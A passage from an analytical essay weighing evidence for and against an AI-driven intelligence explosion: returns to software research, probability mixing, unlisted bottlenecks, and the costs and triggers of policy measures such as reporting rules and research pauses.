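Here f(A) is the speed of improvement at each software level. Growth explodes if this sum is finite, which depends on f(A) at every level, including levels nobody has reached. Even if researchers measured r perfectly while software improved a thousandfold and always found 1.39, r could still fall to 0.7 afterwards, just as it could rise later if they had always found 0.7. Ord concludes that a measured r above 1 is limited evidence for an explosion. He suggests also looking at how r is changing and how far the generation time could fall.

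Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, uses a similar point to argue for scepticism. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers build proportionally better machines, citing the gap between Alan Turing, who designed a computer, and an average person, who could not have. Thorstad replies that one observation from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, can't show that high returns will last. So having only finite data weakens confident forecasts of an explosion as much as it weakens confident denials.

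The result is also less damaging to forecasts of a short burst, because estimating the next three orders of magnitude doesn't require knowing f(A) at every level. The estimates for language models cover a past improvement of about four orders of magnitude, so a burst of three would be no larger than the improvement already studied, although the conditions would be different. Ten years of progress would require ten orders of magnitude, and the data provide very little evidence about the last six.

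The fifth premise describes what outsiders know. Hidden data could just as easily show a bottleneck as an approaching explosion. Chan and colleagues include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, and they too describe the evidence as uncertain, which is a mild sign that the companies' own data don't settle the question. Chan and colleagues wrote in a personal capacity, according to *The window for action may close*, a news report on the paper (Stan, 2026).

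### From ignorance to a probability

The last step needs more than ignorance. Davidson and Houlden's main simulation gives an 18% chance of at least ten years of progress in one year. Suppose a rival model says this is impossible, and call your confidence in the rival w. The combined probability is

(1 − w) × 18%

If you find the two models equally plausible, the result is 9%. If you are 90% confident in the rival, it is 1.8%. It falls below 1% only if you are more than about 94% confident in the rival (w > 1 − 1/18).

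Such a rival model is easy to find. Ten years of total progress from software alone means 20 years of software progress, so anything that kept software research below 20 times its recent pace would rule that out. Scarce computing power might do so, since proposed caps on the speedup range from about four times to more than 1,000 times. The evidence is far too weak to justify 94% confidence that the cap is below 20 times.

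But a sceptic can get close to 1% without being 94% confident in any single obstacle. Suppose scarce computing power, unavoidable waiting times and tasks that only people can do each have a 60% chance of preventing an extreme outcome. If the three are independent, the chance that none of them prevents it is 0.4³, or 6.4%, and the combined probability is just over 1%.

The obstacles are probably correlated, though. AI researchers clever enough to learn from small experiments might also find ways to shorten training runs and automate the remaining human tasks. In the extreme case where the three obstacles always occur together, the chance of escaping all of them is 40% and the combined probability is about 7%. The combined probability therefore depends heavily on how correlated the obstacles are, which nobody has estimated.

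The starting figure of 18% matters just as much. If the simulation had given 2%, 50% confidence in the rival would be enough to reach 1%. With the 32% from its gradual version, you would need 97%. The calculation shows how confident a sceptic has to be in the rival if they give the simulation any credence. It doesn't establish the true probability, because these figures depend on guesses about the first jump and the limits of software.

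### What can we exclude?

We can rule out infinite growth in what a fixed stock of chips can do. Ord quotes the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected extremely fast progress but found it "hard to explain how we could get infinite knowledge" from a finite world. We can also rule out rounds of improvement that take no time, because every calculation on a physical chip takes time.

These exclusions rule out very little. In one of Bostrom's models, as Thorstad describes it, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18. We know only that some of the growth in the last three days is impossible. The earlier growth depends on the model's assumptions, which may be wrong, but physics doesn't rule out a thousandfold improvement.

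Researchers think thirty years of progress in one year, or an explosion that takes days, is unlikely. They base this on estimates of how far software can improve and how short a round can be, and better estimates could make either outcome seem more or less likely.

### The same ignorance leaves room for a fizzle

A blog post from CITP, Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes how self-improvement could continue without the explosion that Good thought certain. Designing machines might be like chess, where large increases in computing power bring steadily smaller gains. If the speed of improvement rises only with the logarithm of a machine's intelligence, its intelligence after a time T has grown roughly in proportion to T·log(T), which is only slightly faster than linear growth.

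The mixing argument also applies to slow progress. In 43% of Davidson and Houlden's runs, software alone produces less than three years of progress in its best year. To put the chance of that result below 1%, someone would have to be about 98% confident in a model that rules it out. If uncertainty is a reason not to rule out extreme outcomes, it is also a reason not to rule out an early fizzle, which is considerably more likely.

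### "Not ruled out" is a weak claim

Our evidence fails to rule out many things, including that AI progress will stop next year. Thorstad writes that it isn't enough to show that very fast growth is physically possible, that the evidence doesn't exclude it, or that a few considerations suggest it. He thinks two of Bostrom's arguments do little more than this. Bostrom suggests that a single software insight might produce superintelligence, or that AI might start improving itself rapidly once it reasons well enough across many fields. Thorstad replies that both are possible, but that Bostrom gives no evidence that either is likely.

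This objection defeats any argument that infers "we should worry" directly from "we don't know". It also applies to the mixing calculation, which requires a reason to give the simulation some weight. The first five premises can't provide that reason, because they only describe what we don't know.

The justification has to come from positive evidence, and there is now some. The feedback loop is a specific mechanism, and parts of it are already operating. Most central estimates of r are above 1. METR's assessment suggests that AI has already sped up progress at Anthropic. None of this shows that an extreme outcome is likely, but few hypotheses that we "can't rule out" have as much evidence. A more modest version of the argument still holds, in which uncertainty widens a forecast that already has some evidence for it.

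### Does such a large claim need stronger evidence?

Thorstad argues that sustained explosive growth is an extraordinary claim, meaning that it is improbable before we look at the evidence, so it needs strong evidence to be credible. Raising its probability from one in a thousand to 18% takes evidence that is about 220 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If you start at 5%, evidence that is about four times as likely is enough. Much of the disagreement about extreme outcomes may come from these starting points, and there is no agreed way to choose one.

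History can support either a high or a low starting point. Ord cites work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that the growth rate of the world's population rose roughly in proportion to the population's size over the last million years, so accelerating growth has a precedent. But Thorstad uses population as a warning. In 1960, a well-known model of this accelerating growth predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026. Instead, the long acceleration ended within a few decades, for reasons the model did not include. Growth slowed, and the projection he cites has the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

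Thorstad's case is strongest against the hypothesis he discusses, in which AI becomes orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously obstruct research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. Making three years of progress in one year is arguably closer to that kind of research. AI companies have already made three years of progress at the normal speed several times, so the claim is only that a much larger workforce could do it faster.

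One of his main pieces of evidence is also weaker than it looks. He points out that the productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, yet chip capacity still doubled about every two years, or roughly 21 doublings in all. Keeping up that pace took about 18 times as much research effort, or a little over four doublings. Dividing 21 by four gives an r of about 5, in line with the estimates for computer hardware mentioned earlier. Since r already includes diminishing returns, using them as a further reason for doubt would count them twice.

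The burden of proof he sets is reasonable for a claim of ten years of progress in one year, and even more reasonable for larger claims. The existing evidence partly meets it for a burst of about three years' worth of progress.

### Bottlenecks that nobody has listed

Every model of an explosion includes only the bottlenecks its authors thought of. In the AI Podcast interview *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, the AI researcher François Chollet says that recursive self-improvement is real but typically doesn't lead to an explosion, because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes him as saying that self-improving systems "tend to display linear or sigmoidal improvement", meaning that they improve steadily or level off. Chollet's main example is civilisation, which has used its discoveries to make further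 discoveries for centuries.

Crivello replies that civilisation has already gone through exponential growth. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) examines only whether Chollet's arguments are valid, not whether an explosion will happen. Even if every self-improving system eventually meets a bottleneck, as Chollet argues, we don't know whether AI would meet it after one order of magnitude of improvement or after ten.

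Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 critique of the AI 2027 scenario, argued that AI can't dramatically speed up AI research because the work is too messy and depends on intuition about data and on lucky finds. It predicted a great deal of progress but "not an obvious acceleration". METR's later finding at Anthropic counts against that prediction, although the lowest reasonable estimate of the speed-up was only a factor of 1.1. The same obstacles could still matter at ten times the pace.

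Bottlenecks that the simulation leaves out should affect the forecasts. Suppose, for illustration, that each year's worth of progress during an explosion has a 10% chance of running into one that ends the explosion.

| Progress in one year | Chance of meeting no unlisted obstacle | Davidson and Houlden's probability | After allowing for unlisted obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 73% | 57% | 42% |
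| At least 10 years | 35% | 18% | 6% |

The adjustment lowers the chance of ten years by two-thirds but the chance of three years by only a quarter. Chollet's objection is therefore still a reason to lower the probability of extreme outcomes, especially the most extreme ones. It could bring the probability close to zero only if unlisted obstacles were much more common than the adjustment assumes.

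The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on adoption. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will change society gradually, as earlier technologies did. A report by the publisher O'Reilly quotes Narayanan's view that recursive self-improvement would be no exception. The report gives the example of ChatGPT's reasoning models. Fewer than 1% of free users and 7% of paying users had been using them on a typical day, even though the models were much more capable.

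*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, a blog essay, distinguishes faster improvement in AI models from faster change in society. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect a delay between the two, but a much weaker reason to doubt the feedback loop. The loop only requires the AI company itself to adopt its models, and Anthropic already uses AI for most of its coding.

### When is it worth acting?

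A small chance of a very large harm can justify action, but not every action. A measure is worth taking if

p × s × L > C

where p is the probability of an explosion, L is the harm it would do, s is the share of that harm the measure would prevent, and C is what the measure costs, including any harm it causes itself. Suppose L is 10,000 in some unit. A reporting rule that costs 1 and prevents 1% of the harm is worth having if p is above 1%. A long halt to AI research that costs 1,000 and prevents half of the harm is worth it only if p is above 20%. At a probability of 6%, the reporting rule passes easily and the halt fails.

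A well-known weakness of the formula is that a large enough L can justify almost any measure at almost any probability. With an L of 1,000,000, the halt would be worth it at a probability of 0.2%. This is one reason to insist on positive evidence before multiplying by the stakes. Another is that a drastic measure could itself do very large harm, for example by leaving advanced AI in the hands of one government, in which case C grows along with L.

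Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can estimate p meaningfully. According to Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of their essay, they contrast AI risk with insurance, where companies set prices using records of many past losses. They are right that the 18% is not that kind of estimate. But a government that declines to estimate p still has to decide what to do, and doing nothing means acting as if p were low.

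They propose reducing uncertainty and making society more resilient, including through measures that help however AI develops. They argue that drastic interventions designed for superintelligent AI that people can't control would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

### Preparing in advance

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures now and activate them as evidence emerges, because progress during an explosion would be too fast for normal policymaking. The 17-month example supports their argument, because most of the acceleration comes in the last five months and few legislatures could write and pass a good law in that time.

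The least demanding measures they suggest include standard reports on how far companies have automated their research, and emergency plans for a sudden loss of jobs or control. A more demanding option would place independent evaluators inside AI companies, much as the American nuclear regulator keeps inspectors at power plants. Governments could also work with data centres on ways to pause particular research projects. Chan and colleagues would apply the strictest reporting and auditing rules mainly to the companies furthest ahead in automating research, so smaller developers would bear little of the burden.

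They and Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree on measurement. Better data would be useful whether or not an explosion is coming, and could lower the chance of a mistaken intervention. The two sides disagree mainly about limits on development.

Thorstad gives reasons to wait if the danger is distant. Later generations will know more and have more money, and measures designed for today's AI may not suit later systems, just as safety methods for the rule-based expert systems of earlier decades might be of little use for today's models. The argument was stronger when full automation seemed far away. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can do months-long research projects by mid-2028, and waiting for another generation makes little sense on that timescale.

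### The cost of a false alarm

If governments slowed AI research when no explosion was coming, people would wait longer for the benefits of that research. Chan and colleagues think an explosion could bring new medical treatments forward by years or decades, so a needless delay could cost lives. Governments could also abuse the power to slow research, and rivals who believed an explosion was coming might race ahead or attack. A government that raised a false alarm would probably find it harder to persuade people the next time.

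Ord's result means that no measurement of returns can confirm that an explosion has begun. False alarms are therefore difficult to avoid, and a rule that required such confirmation would never take effect. Basing rules on the observed pace of progress makes more sense, because fast progress could be dangerous even without an explosion.

The measured pace is uncertain too. METR estimates a speed-up of two for Anthropic, but the true figure could be 1.3 or 3, so a rule meant to apply at twice the old pace could easily take effect by mistake. If the relative error stayed the same, a measured speed-up of five would mean a true one of at least three. Governments could therefore require more reporting and outside evaluation at a measured speed-up of two, where a mistake would do little harm, and consider a pause only at five or more.
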